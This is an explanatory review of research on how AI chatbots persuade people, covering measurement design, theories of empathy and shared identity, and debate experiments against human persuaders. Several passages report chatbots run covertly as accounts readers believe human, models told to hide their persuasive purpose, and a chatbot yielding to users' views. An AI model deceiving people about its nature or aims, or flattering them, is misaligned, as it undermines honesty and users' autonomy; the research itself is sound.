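# How AI chatbots change people's views in online communities, and what empathy and shared identity contribute

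## What is measured when a chatbot changes someone's view

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and write a new reply each time. Researchers have had chatbots argue with people about conspiracy theories, immigration, taxes and charity, and many of those people changed their opinions. Chatbots now also take part in online communities, sometimes openly and sometimes through accounts that readers believe are human.

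Psychologists long ago asked how much persuasion between people depends on the arguments, on the listener feeling understood, and on the speaker belonging to the listener's group. Chatbots are an unusual and useful test case because they have no feelings and belong to no group. "Changed their mind" can mean several different things, which researchers measure separately.

### Belief, attitude, certainty, moral judgement, behaviour

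Suppose residents of a town are arguing on a local forum about a plan to open a hostel for homeless people. One of them, Ana, thinks that burglaries rise near hostels. This is a belief, a claim about the world that is either true or false. Her opposition to the plan is an attitude, an evaluation for or against something. She can hold either with more or less certainty. She may also think it wrong for a town to turn homeless people away (a moral judgement) and still oppose this hostel on this street. Signing the petition against it would be a behaviour.

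Any of these can change without the others. After seeing good crime figures, Ana might drop the burglary claim but stay opposed because of the noise. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports a similar result from two experiments run during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Participants saw journalistic fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims about crime and jobs. Their factual beliefs became more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but their attitudes toward Trump did not measurably change.

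Certainty needs its own measure because people can become less sure of a view without changing sides. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI's reply, and rate them again. People could not choose 50, so they had to take a side. A "belief switch" meant crossing to the other side, and a "belief shift" meant any movement in conviction toward or away from the AI's position. Going from 52 to 48 therefore counts as a switch, even though it is a much smaller shift than going from 90 to 60, which does not. Very confident replies shifted people's conviction but were less effective at making them change sides.

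The gap between attitude and behaviour matters most in practice. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots urged people to sign real petitions. The correlation between how much each version of the chatbot raised support for the petition and how much it raised signing was 0.05 across the fifteen versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. The versions that were best at changing attitudes were therefore not the best at getting signatures. With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the gap has a plausible explanation: the attitude change came mainly from people who did not yet support the cause, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

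### Rate, chat, rate again

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 76,977 people. Each participant received a political issue, rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained the rating in a text box. One group then chatted for two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them, while a comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Both groups then rated the same three statements again. The persuasive effect is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the comparison group.

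In an invented example that shows why the subtraction matters, researchers recruit residents who rate the statement "The town should open the hostel" below 50. They randomly assign each resident to a chatbot that argues for the hostel or one that talks about gardening.

| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about the hostel | 30 | 42 | +12 |
| Chat about gardening | 30 | 34 | +4 |

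The effect is 12 − 4 = 8 points. Anyone who looked only at the first row would overstate it by half.

When people rate a hostel higher after a chat about gardening, the chat probably isn't the cause. Ratings vary from one occasion to the next, and the researchers selected only people whose first ratings were low. Some of those people would normally answer about 55 but happened to answer 45 that day, so their second ratings tend to rise back towards 55. This is called regression to the mean, and it appears whenever a study selects people for an extreme answer. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) faced the same problem because it analysed only people who rated their own conspiracy theory at 50 or above. Its comparison group talked with an AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats versus dogs.

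A comparison group that also chats with an AI, but about something unrelated, is called an active control. Not every study has one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, showed one comparison group an unrelated 30-second video, while people in the chatbot group could talk for up to 500 seconds. A difference between those groups could include the effect of several minutes of friendly attention, which makes it hard to tell what empathy adds. An active control, such as a chat about cats, removes most of that effect from the comparison.

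Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary between people. If ratings among the recruits have an SD of 16, the hostel effect is 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 SD. But the recruits are all opponents, so their ratings probably vary less than those of residents overall. If the SD among all residents were 25, the same 8 points would be 0.32 SD. A large standardized effect can therefore result from a sample of people with similar views as well as from a persuasive chatbot.

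The choice of unit can also change how large a real result seems. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot openly argue, in a single conversation, against people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is about 12 percent of the distance from one end of the scale to the other. When the researchers reduced one of their three questions to support versus no support, the same conversation moved a net 21 percent of people to the side it argued for. Reports tend to call both figures "percentage points", although the first is a distance along a scale and the second is a share of people.

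Asking the same question twice can distort the results, because the first rating may prompt people to think about the subject, commit them to an answer, or reveal the study's purpose. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, compared asking once with asking twice in six studies and found little or no distortion. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, made the same comparison with 13,163 Americans and found slightly smaller effects when people had rated the matter beforehand. They still recommend asking twice because it is much more precise. To detect an effect of 0.20 SD reliably, a study needs about 1,000 people if it asks once and between 200 and 600 if it asks twice. None of these experiments involved chatbots, but if the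 result carries over, the usual design of asking twice slightly underestimates chatbots' effects.

Politeness is harder to deal with. Someone who has just heard ten minutes of argument for the hostel may move the slider up to be polite. Nobody in the gardening group has that reason to move it, so the subtraction doesn't remove the effect of politeness. One check is to ask people again later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked 2,782 people to rate their views again five to ten months after a conversation. Among people who had talked with an AI, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers argue that effects lasting months are hard to explain as people saying what the experimenters wanted to hear. That seems right about the remaining 1.9 points, but the other 11 could be persuasion that faded or mere politeness,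 and the follow-up cannot separate the two.

The wording of the rated statement can also be misleading. In the original conspiracy experiments, an AI wrote the statement from the participant's account, often including the evidence the participant had cited. A lower rating might then mean only that the participant now doubted that evidence. Costello and colleagues tested a version without the evidence and still found the effect.

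### Three kinds of empathy, and what shared identity is not

Expressed empathy is wording that acknowledges another person's feelings or situation, such as "You've had two break-ins this year, so of course the plan worries you." The speaker need not feel anything. Perceived empathy is how understood the listener feels. Researchers measure it by asking the listener. For instance, Ana might rate the sentence "The other side in this chat understood me." An empathy induction asks the listener to consider a third party's feelings, as in "Think how this thread reads to a man who slept in a doorway last night." It requires no understanding of Ana, and she may well take it as a reproach.

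A chatbot can produce the first and the third on instruction. Perceived empathy is the listener's impression, and it depends on more than kind words. In one condition of the study that compared AI with expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short messages written at human speed. People's sense of being understood fell by 6.8 points out of 100, although the restriction changed only length and pace. In the same paper's fundraising experiment, people rated the AI above professional canvassers on every scale, and the researchers suspect that a general sense of having been convinced raised all the scores. So a finding that persuaded people felt more understood is weak evidence that feeling understood persuaded them, since the persuasion may have come first. Testing the cause requires an experiment that varies the chatbot's words.

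Shared social identity is the sense that speaker and listener belong to the same group, such as a party, an ethnic group or a forum. The groups a person counts as "us" are in-groups, and the ones they count as "them" are out-groups. Someone who says "I've lived on this street for twenty years too" is claiming a shared identity. Shared identity is easily confused with similarity and agreement. Similarity is having a trait in common, such as having small children, which may never make either person feel they belong to the same group. Agreement is holding the same opinion, and a person can disagree with a neighbour in their in-group or agree with an outsider they dislike.

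Personalization means fitting the message to facts about the listener. A chatbot that mentions Ana's break-ins is personalizing without claiming to belong to any group. In a large study of political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's earlier ratings and explanations, and in some versions their age, gender, party and other details. Personalization increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes an experiment in which similar knowledge made people follow a chatbot's advice on fitness, nutrition and investment more closely, but it had only 113 participants. The larger study should count for more on political opinions. However, a small effect of personalization does not show that shared identity has a small effect.

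Researchers in this field sometimes use "identity" to mean something other than shared identity. Chaves and Gerosa (2020), in *How should my chatbot interact?*, list it among the social features of chatbots and mean the persona a designer gives the program. In the petition experiments, one strategy that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was "identity labeling", which tells the listener that they are the sort of person who acts on their values. Their "emotional activation" strategy includes an empathy induction but combines it with moral outrage, so its results cannot isolate the effect of empathy.

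### What people call a bot

A scripted bot follows rules and sends prewritten lines. ELIZA, from 1966, is an early example. Scripted bots are useful for research because everyone in a group can receive the same sentence, so the experimenter knows exactly what people read.

In a Wizard of Oz study, participants think they are talking to a program, but a person types the replies. Nine of the 56 chatbot studies that Chaves and Gerosa reviewed worked this way. Some field experiments on social media also use the word "bot" for accounts whose replies a researcher picks and posts by hand. Both kinds of study can show how people respond to a message or to a label, but not what an AI would have written.

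Researchers can choose the instructions they give a chatbot built on a large language model, but as Vonschallen and colleagues point out, nobody can fully predict its output. One instruction can therefore change several things at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of the model GPT-4o to rely on information, its conversations contained more than 25 checkable claims on average, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. An instruction to be warm could also change the length or the number of checkable claims, and researchers who don't measure these may attribute their effects to warmth.

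People can be told that they are talking to an AI and, separately, that it is trying to persuade them. A covert AI account hides that it is an AI and usually that it is trying to persuade. In the petition experiments, participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the models were instructed not to reveal their purpose. Costello and colleagues told one group in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and it still changed their conspiracy beliefs.

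### A private chat and a public thread

In nearly all of these experiments, one person talks with one chatbot and then rates their view on a slider that no one they know will see. In a forum thread, the person who started it can answer or ignore any reply, and other users join in, so several comments may contribute to a change of view. Conceding a point is also public. Some people will refuse to do it even when they are persuaded, and others may do it out of courtesy when they are not. Most readers never post, so the thread doesn't show whether their opinions changed.

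Researchers who study forums usually have no rating of a user's view from before the exchange, so they rely on public signs such as the delta, which users of the Reddit debating forum r/changemyview award to a comment that changed their view. Random assignment is also harder, because people in both groups can read the same comment.

A single comment may also persuade less than a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 percent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52 percent more with the later GPT-4.5. But when Costello and colleagues replaced a dialogue about conspiracy theories with a single message, they saw no substantial loss of persuasion. Their message answered reasons that the participant had just written down, which may explain the difference. A forum reply can also answer the reasons given by the person who opened the thread, but everyone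 else reads a reply to reasons they didn't give.

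## What research on human persuaders predicts

Psychologists developed most theories of persuasion by studying people talking to other people, and those theories give several reasons to expect chatbots to be unpersuasive. People take many of their views from groups they belong to, and a chatbot isn't a member of any group. People also believe speakers they trust, and belonging to the same group is one source of trust. They become defensive when they feel judged, so a persuader may need to make them feel understood. There is real evidence for these claims, but most of it supports only narrower versions of them.

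### Learning from one's own group

Social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, proposes that people get part of their identity from the groups they belong to. Turner's later self-categorization theory addresses when people think of themselves as group members rather than as individuals, and how doing so affects them. *Social Influence and Group Identity* (Spears, 2021) reviews research on how group identity affects social influence.

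Ana, for example, opposes the hostel on her street. While she thinks of herself as a resident, she expects other residents to agree with her because they are in the same position. If they tell her the hostel would be fine, she has a reason to doubt her own view. If someone in another city says the same thing, she can put the disagreement down to their not living there.

Psychologists often distinguish two reasons other people influence us: they may know something we don't, and we may want their approval. Self-categorization theorists argue that both depend on seeing the other person as one of "us". If they are right, a chatbot should not influence people in either way, because it has never lived among them and they would not see it as one of "us".

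Experiments that attributed arguments to either an in-group or an out-group suggest that in-group sources are more persuasive only when the group is relevant to the issue. A fellow resident should be more persuasive than an outsider about the hostel, but not about vaccines. The advantage also depends on whom Ana sees as a resident, so a covert account that passes for a neighbour should benefit as much as a real neighbour would.

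### Trust in the speaker, and when it counts

Source credibility is how knowledgeable and honest listeners think a speaker is. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) summarizes decades of research in which credible speakers were generally more persuasive and people often trusted members of their own group more. Credibility probably matters most to listeners who have no opinion yet, because they have little else to judge by. It probably matters less to Ana, who already has an opinion, and to anyone who opens a forum thread by defending one.

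Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model is a more general account of when the speaker matters. "Elaboration" here means thinking about the message. People who are motivated and able to think about it take the central route and weigh the arguments. Others take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as how attractive the speaker is or whether other people seem to agree. Vonschallen and colleagues note that opinions formed by the peripheral route tend to be less stable.

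*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) tested a closely related theory. Participants read a message from a likable or an unlikable speaker who gave either six arguments or two. Some expected to discuss the topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it. These participants changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Participants who expected to discuss something else changed their opinions more when the speaker was likable, regardless of the number of arguments.

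If Ana is thinking hard about the hostel, a chatbot with good arguments should be persuasive even without charm. But the number of arguments is an ambiguous measure, because someone may assume that a speaker with six reasons is probably right without weighing any of them. A chatbot that packs a conversation with checkable claims may also persuade people this way.

Broockman and colleagues reasoned that people in a conversation have to think in order to reply, so a speaker's personal characteristics should matter little. They pooled 6,139 observations from eight American experiments in which people were paired largely at random for conversations about transgender rights, immigration, abortion or hostility between political parties. In the door-to-door experiments, the conversations changed attitudes by about 0.10 SD on average. Sharing the canvasser's race added 0.007 SD, and the 95 percent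 confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than about 0.06 SD. Matching on gender or age did not reliably help either. Of the academics and campaigners they surveyed, 80 percent had expected a shared race to help.

This is good evidence that a chatbot loses little in conversation by having no race, age or gender, but weaker evidence about shared identity. Being similar in age, for example, need not create a shared identity, and the matched characteristic was often irrelevant to the topic, in which case self-categorization theory predicts no advantage. Broockman and colleagues did not test shared ideology, and no one in these experiments claimed to be a fellow member of a forum.

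### Feeling judged, and what deep canvassing changes

A good argument from a trusted speaker can still fail if accepting it is unpleasant. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) say that people who change their minds have to admit they were wrong, may have to disagree with a party they identify with, and may feel manipulated. A persuader who condemns their views makes all of this worse.

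Deep canvassing is meant to make it easier for people to change their views. Canvassers ask people for their views, listen without judging, tell a story about someone the issue affects, and often ask for a story in return. Listening should make people less defensive. Stories should prompt fewer counterarguments, since an account of what happened to someone is harder to answer than a statistic about immigration, which people can easily meet with "but they will still compete for our jobs."

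In 2014, a paper in *Science* reported that short conversations had lastingly changed people's opinions about gay marriage. The journal retracted it months later, after the paper's first author admitted falsifying details of the study (Retraction Watch, *Science advances incrementally*, 2016). Broockman and Kalla had found the problems while trying to repeat the work. They then ran their own trial in South Florida, where canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes about transgender people or, in the comparison group, about recycling. Among the 501 voters who came to the door, those in the transgender conversation group were afterwards more accepting of transgender people than the comparison group by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, and the difference lasted at least three months.

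That trial could not show which part of the conversation mattered, so Kalla and Broockman compared two versions in the first of their 2019 experiments. They recruited 7,870 registered voters through a survey that did not mention canvassing and randomly assigned them to three groups. Canvassers reached 2,374 of them. The full version included non-judgmental listening, stories, corrections of common misconceptions about unauthorized immigrants, and arguments. The short version left out the exchange of stories but kept the corrections and arguments. The third group had a one-minute chat about something else.

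Across follow-up surveys that ended about four and a half months later, the full conversation improved attitudes by 0.08 SD. The short one had an effect of 0.02 SD, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. On average, people in the comparison group strongly supported 29 percent of the pro-immigrant policies, compared with 33 percent in the full-conversation group. These figures include people who opened the door and then refused to talk. Among those who started the conversation, the estimated effect was 0.12 SD.

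The full conversation also lasted 11 minutes rather than 5, so extra time with a friendly stranger might explain part of the difference. Kalla and Broockman doubt this because longer conversations did no better in their second experiment. In that experiment, canvassers showed voters a video in which a transgender woman described a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's restroom. Some canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters, while others only discussed the video. Both versions had an effect of 0.08 SD. In a third experiment, canvassers exchanged stories with voters by telephone, and the effect was 0.04 SD.

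In later trials, Kalla and Broockman (2023, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*) found that telling voters about the experience of someone in the out-group was as effective on its own as when canvassers also asked voters for a comparable experience from their own lives.

*Listen for a change?* reports the most direct test of listening. In video conversations with 1,485 Americans, the experiment separately varied whether trained canvassers told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they practised high-quality, non-judgmental listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and these effects were still present five weeks later. Listening made people think better of the canvasser and think more about what they heard, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

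This result seriously challenges the premise that a persuader must make people feel understood. Listening well is a form of expressed empathy, and in this experiment it improved the relationship without making the conversation more persuasive. The story was closer to an empathy induction, because it drew attention to a third party. The canvassers who did not practise good listening were presumably still civil, so the experiment doesn't show that contempt would be harmless. A program can also pass on a story about a third party, and *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since tried the method without human canvassers.

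The effect also lasts longer on some subjects than on others. Brock‐Petroshius and Gilens (2025), in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti‐Carceral Attitudes?*, used deep canvassing to build support for putting fewer people in jail. The effect was still there after one week, but it was much less reliable after six months or once people had seen an opposing message.

### Which human comments win deltas

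People who post on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their views, unlike the people canvassers visit uninvited. According to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), the original poster sets out a view and the reasons for it in at least 500 characters, and other users challenge it. A poster who awards a delta, which marks a reply that changed their view, also explains what changed. By March 2023 the forum had more than 3 million users.

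In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) studied more than 20,000 discussions from 2013 to 2015 on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Even though posters there had invited others to change their minds, about 70 percent of those in the active discussions awarded no delta, the forum's marker for a changed view.

Entering a discussion early was strongly associated with success. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Early entry was also an advantage among people commenting for the first time, so the pattern is not due only to experienced users arriving sooner. Some back-and-forth with the poster was also associated with success, but none of the 129 challengers who replied six or more times in one exchange won a delta.

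Tan and colleagues studied wording by pairing each winning comment with an unsuccessful reply to the same post that used similar vocabulary. The winning comments tended to be longer, include links and use calmer language. They also used more words that were not in the post, but matched it more closely in their use of common function words such as "the" and "of". A statistical model using only measures of overlap with the post picked the winner about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent using only length and 50 percent by guessing. *Winning Arguments* does not claim that any of these features caused comments to persuade.

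If new content does help, it still has to connect with what the poster thinks. The *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018), a later attempt to predict changes of view on the forum, draws on the older idea that persuasive arguments build on premises the listener already accepts.

A chatbot can easily reply quickly and write long, calm comments full of links. Empathy and identity may still matter on the forum. Counts of positive or intense words are a crude measure of whether a comment acknowledges someone's situation. And because everyone who comments is, as far as the poster can tell, a fellow user, comparing human challengers' comments can't show what membership of the forum adds.

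### Reasons to expect more from a machine

The computers-as-social-actors hypothesis, which Clifford Nass and colleagues put forward in the 1990s, holds that people apply their ordinary social habits to computers that give social cues. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the hypothesis applies to chatbots, whose cues include responsive conversation and apparent empathy. On this view, a sympathetic remark about Ana's break-ins could help persuade her even though the program feels nothing.

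Researchers disagree about how carefully people think during a conversation. Some whom Foote and colleagues cite expect a chatbot's social cues to push people towards mental shortcuts, which would make warmth matter more and facts less. Broockman and colleagues expect people to think harder when they talk with each other, because answering takes thought. If chatting with a program takes the same effort, its arguments should matter more than its social cues.

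A machine may also seem impartial. Ana might suspect that a canvasser from a housing charity wants something from her, while a program doesn't belong to a political party or own a house on the street. That could make the program more credible to her, at least until she considers who wrote its instructions.

Foote and colleagues cite evidence that people disclose more to a machine because they are less afraid that it will judge them. For the same reason, they might find it less embarrassing to concede a point to one. This would remove only some of the difficulties that Kalla and Broockman describe. Ana would still have to admit to herself that she was wrong, and she might find it more humiliating to have been persuaded by a program. In a public thread, other users would still see her concede. Researchers have run experiments on whether people do argue less with a machine.

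The table shows what each theory implies would happen if a researcher removed empathy, shared identity or facts from a chatbot's messages and changed nothing else. The entries are inferences, since most of the theories predate such chatbots.

| Theory | Without empathy | Without shared identity | Without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-categorization | Little loss if the listener still sees an in-group member | Large loss if the group bears on the issue | Smaller loss if the in-group's position is clear |
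| Source credibility | Some loss if warmth had built trust | Some loss, unless the chatbot seems expert or impartial | Loss if it now seems less expert |
| Elaboration likelihood, attentive listener | Little loss | Little loss unless identity bears on the issue | Large loss |
| Elaboration likelihood, inattentive listener | Some loss | Some loss | Little loss if the message still looks well argued |
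| Self-image, as in deep canvassing | Large loss, though the listening trial contradicts this | No clear prediction | Little loss if a story remains |
| Computers as social actors | Loss, even though the empathy was simulated | Loss, even though the identity was simulated | No clear prediction |

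## Debate experiments: how far chatbots move opinions

A direct test of those predictions would remove empathy, shared identity or facts from a chatbot's messages one at a time. Debate experiments are cruder. Researchers give a chatbot and a person the same persuasive task and compare how much their listeners' views change. This measures how much persuasion there is to explain. It can't isolate the cause, but a few of the experiments contain good clues about it.

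### GPT-4 in a timed debate

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, staged 600 debates with 900 Americans recruited online. Each debate was about one of 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and the opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The researchers assigned sides at random, whatever the participants believed. Participants rated the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. They spent four minutes writing an opening argument, three on a rebuttal and three on a conclusion. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

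Because participants argued different sides, Salvi and colleagues reversed some of the ratings so that a higher score always meant more agreement with the opponent. Suppose Ana had to argue for the hostel, and rated the proposal 4 before the debate and 3 afterwards. Subtracting each rating from 6 gives 2 and 3, so she moved one point toward her opponent's side.

GPT-4 with a profile was clearly more persuasive than human opponents without one, raising the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent by 81.2 percent. Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean winning 64.4 percent of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. On the five-point scale, the difference was 0.36 points. Without a profile, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 percent higher than a human's, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 16.2 percent lower to 77.3 percent higher. Human opponents did not measurably benefit from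 the profiles, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use them.

The paper also originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with a profile than without one, but this was a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain in odds at 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6 percent, which is not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with a profile could out-argue ordinary people, but not whether the profile contributed much. Other evidence suggests that it didn't. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tailored political messages to as many as nine personal attributes and did no better, on average, than a well-written generic message. The much larger 2025 study of political issues put the average gain from personalization at less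 than half a point out of 100.

Most of these debates failed to persuade. Participants tended to finish closer to the side they had argued themselves, except when they faced GPT-4 with a profile. GPT-4's lead was therefore measured against debates in which participants, on the whole, moved away from their opponent's view. One likely reason is that people can persuade themselves by writing arguments for a position.

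In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who defended their own view against an AI's objections softened their stance. Compared with people who wrote an essay alone, their opinions became less polarized by 0.43 standard deviations, and their feelings about the two sides by 0.33. People who had to argue against their own view changed less. Those who defended their own view also showed more cognitive empathy (thinking about how someone else sees things) during the session, but had no lasting increase in their general tendency to empathize.

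The texts of Salvi's debates give a hint about how empathy and shared identity affect persuasion. Salvi and colleagues had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the humans wrote more. The humans also told more stories, expressed more support and trust, and appealed more often to what they had in common with their opponent, while GPT-4 relied on logic and facts. The humans' warmer style was no more persuasive than GPT-4's terse one, but the experiment didn't assign styles at random, so something else about the humans' arguments may have made them less persuasive.

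GPT-4 was persuasive even though participants recognized it as an AI in about three out of four debates. People who thought they had faced an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. Salvi and colleagues warn against concluding that this belief caused the larger shift. Some people may have decided that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were so good.

### Against champions and canvassers

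Ordinary participants in online surveys aren't necessarily good at persuasion and have little reason to try hard, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for better human opponents for the AI in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. This is the June 2026 version of the paper whose later follow-up found that most of the AI's effect had faded within months. It covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

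Three of the experiments concerned British policy proposals, each worded to include a drawback. One proposal was to let in more immigrants despite the extra pressure on services such as schools and hospitals. Participants exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. When the persuader was an AI, it was one of several leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information. An active control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

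| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's human opponents were skilled persuaders. The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Even so, the gap between a champion debater and a random member of the public was 3.6 points, smaller than the gap between the AI and the debaters.

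Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, since an average can hide a few exceptional people. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. Each person had held too few conversations for a precise estimate, so the statistical model pulled individual estimates towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a margin that would count as significant on its own, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

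The AI's lead was larger among people who initially agreed less, who are the hardest to persuade. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment tried to close the gap in two ways, by improving the humans and by handicapping the AI.

Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not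 have made them more persuasive. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead in that experiment.

The handicap removed two advantages that any program has over a person at a keyboard. In the first experiment, debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds to do it, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. To produce a human pace, the researchers delayed each of the AI's replies by a randomly varying time that averaged 92 seconds. Length was more troublesome, because the models followed word limits only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for this with a new target every day:

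target = (*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *p* is the share of the conversations already collected, and *M* is the model's average length so far. If *E* is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40 percent of its conversations, the new target is (51 − 24) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. Shorter messages later make up for overlong ones early on, so the model's final average matches the debaters'.

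Under these limits, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the restricted AI did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted one. The researchers imposed the delay and the word limit together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the explanation is the number of checkable claims the AI made. The restriction cut these from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, the unrestricted AI had no clear advantage over people. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

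This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but it doesn't fully explain the results. Judging by the coaching figures, debaters made about three checkable claims per conversation before coaching and between four and five afterwards. The restricted AI made about 12, yet was only as persuasive as they were. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have been clearly more persuasive, so the debaters seem to have persuaded more per claim. They may have picked better claims or explained them better. They may also have treated their listeners in a way that made the claims easier to accept, in which case empathy may have contributed. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

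### Whether the AI seemed cold

After each conversation, people rated their partner on seven scales. The restriction lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Enjoyment fell by 6.4 points and the sense of being understood by 6.8, but people rated the AI 7.5 points more human.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the restriction acted mainly on information rather than warmth. That is fair, but listeners' sense of being understood fell more than half as much as the perceived strength of the arguments. A 51-word reply often lacks the room that a 294-word reply has to restate a worry before answering it. Listeners therefore found the restricted AI both less informative and less understanding, so its tie with the debaters is a poor test of whether facts or empathy matter more.

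In the fourth experiment, the researchers hired 18 professional canvassers to compete with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for donations to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told the AI to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves. They avoided general information about the cause because Hackenburg and colleagues had found in the petition experiments that this strategy was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

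The AI raised more money than the canvassers did, because more people donated and donors gave more. When the researchers offered participants another £1 several months later, they could no longer detect an effect on donations.

People rated the AI above the canvassers for empathy, enjoyment and all seven persuasive tactics measured, six of which it had not been told to use. They may have rated it higher across the board because it had convinced them, but even then the ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots persuade despite seeming cold.

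### When the chatbot gives way

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They recruited 266 Americans and drew on 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Some participants talked for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which was instructed to oppose their view. The comparison group read a statement against their view and could search the web.

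On a five-point scale, people who chatted with GPT-4o changed their opinions by an average of 0.87 points, and people who read the statement by 0.75, a difference that could easily be chance. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the participants raised their average change only to 0.93. The chatbot's own rating of the proposition, which the researchers collected after the conversation, changed more, by 1.19 points without the personal information and 1.48 with it. In 89 of the 166 chats, the two sides ended up closer mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 36 mainly because the person did.

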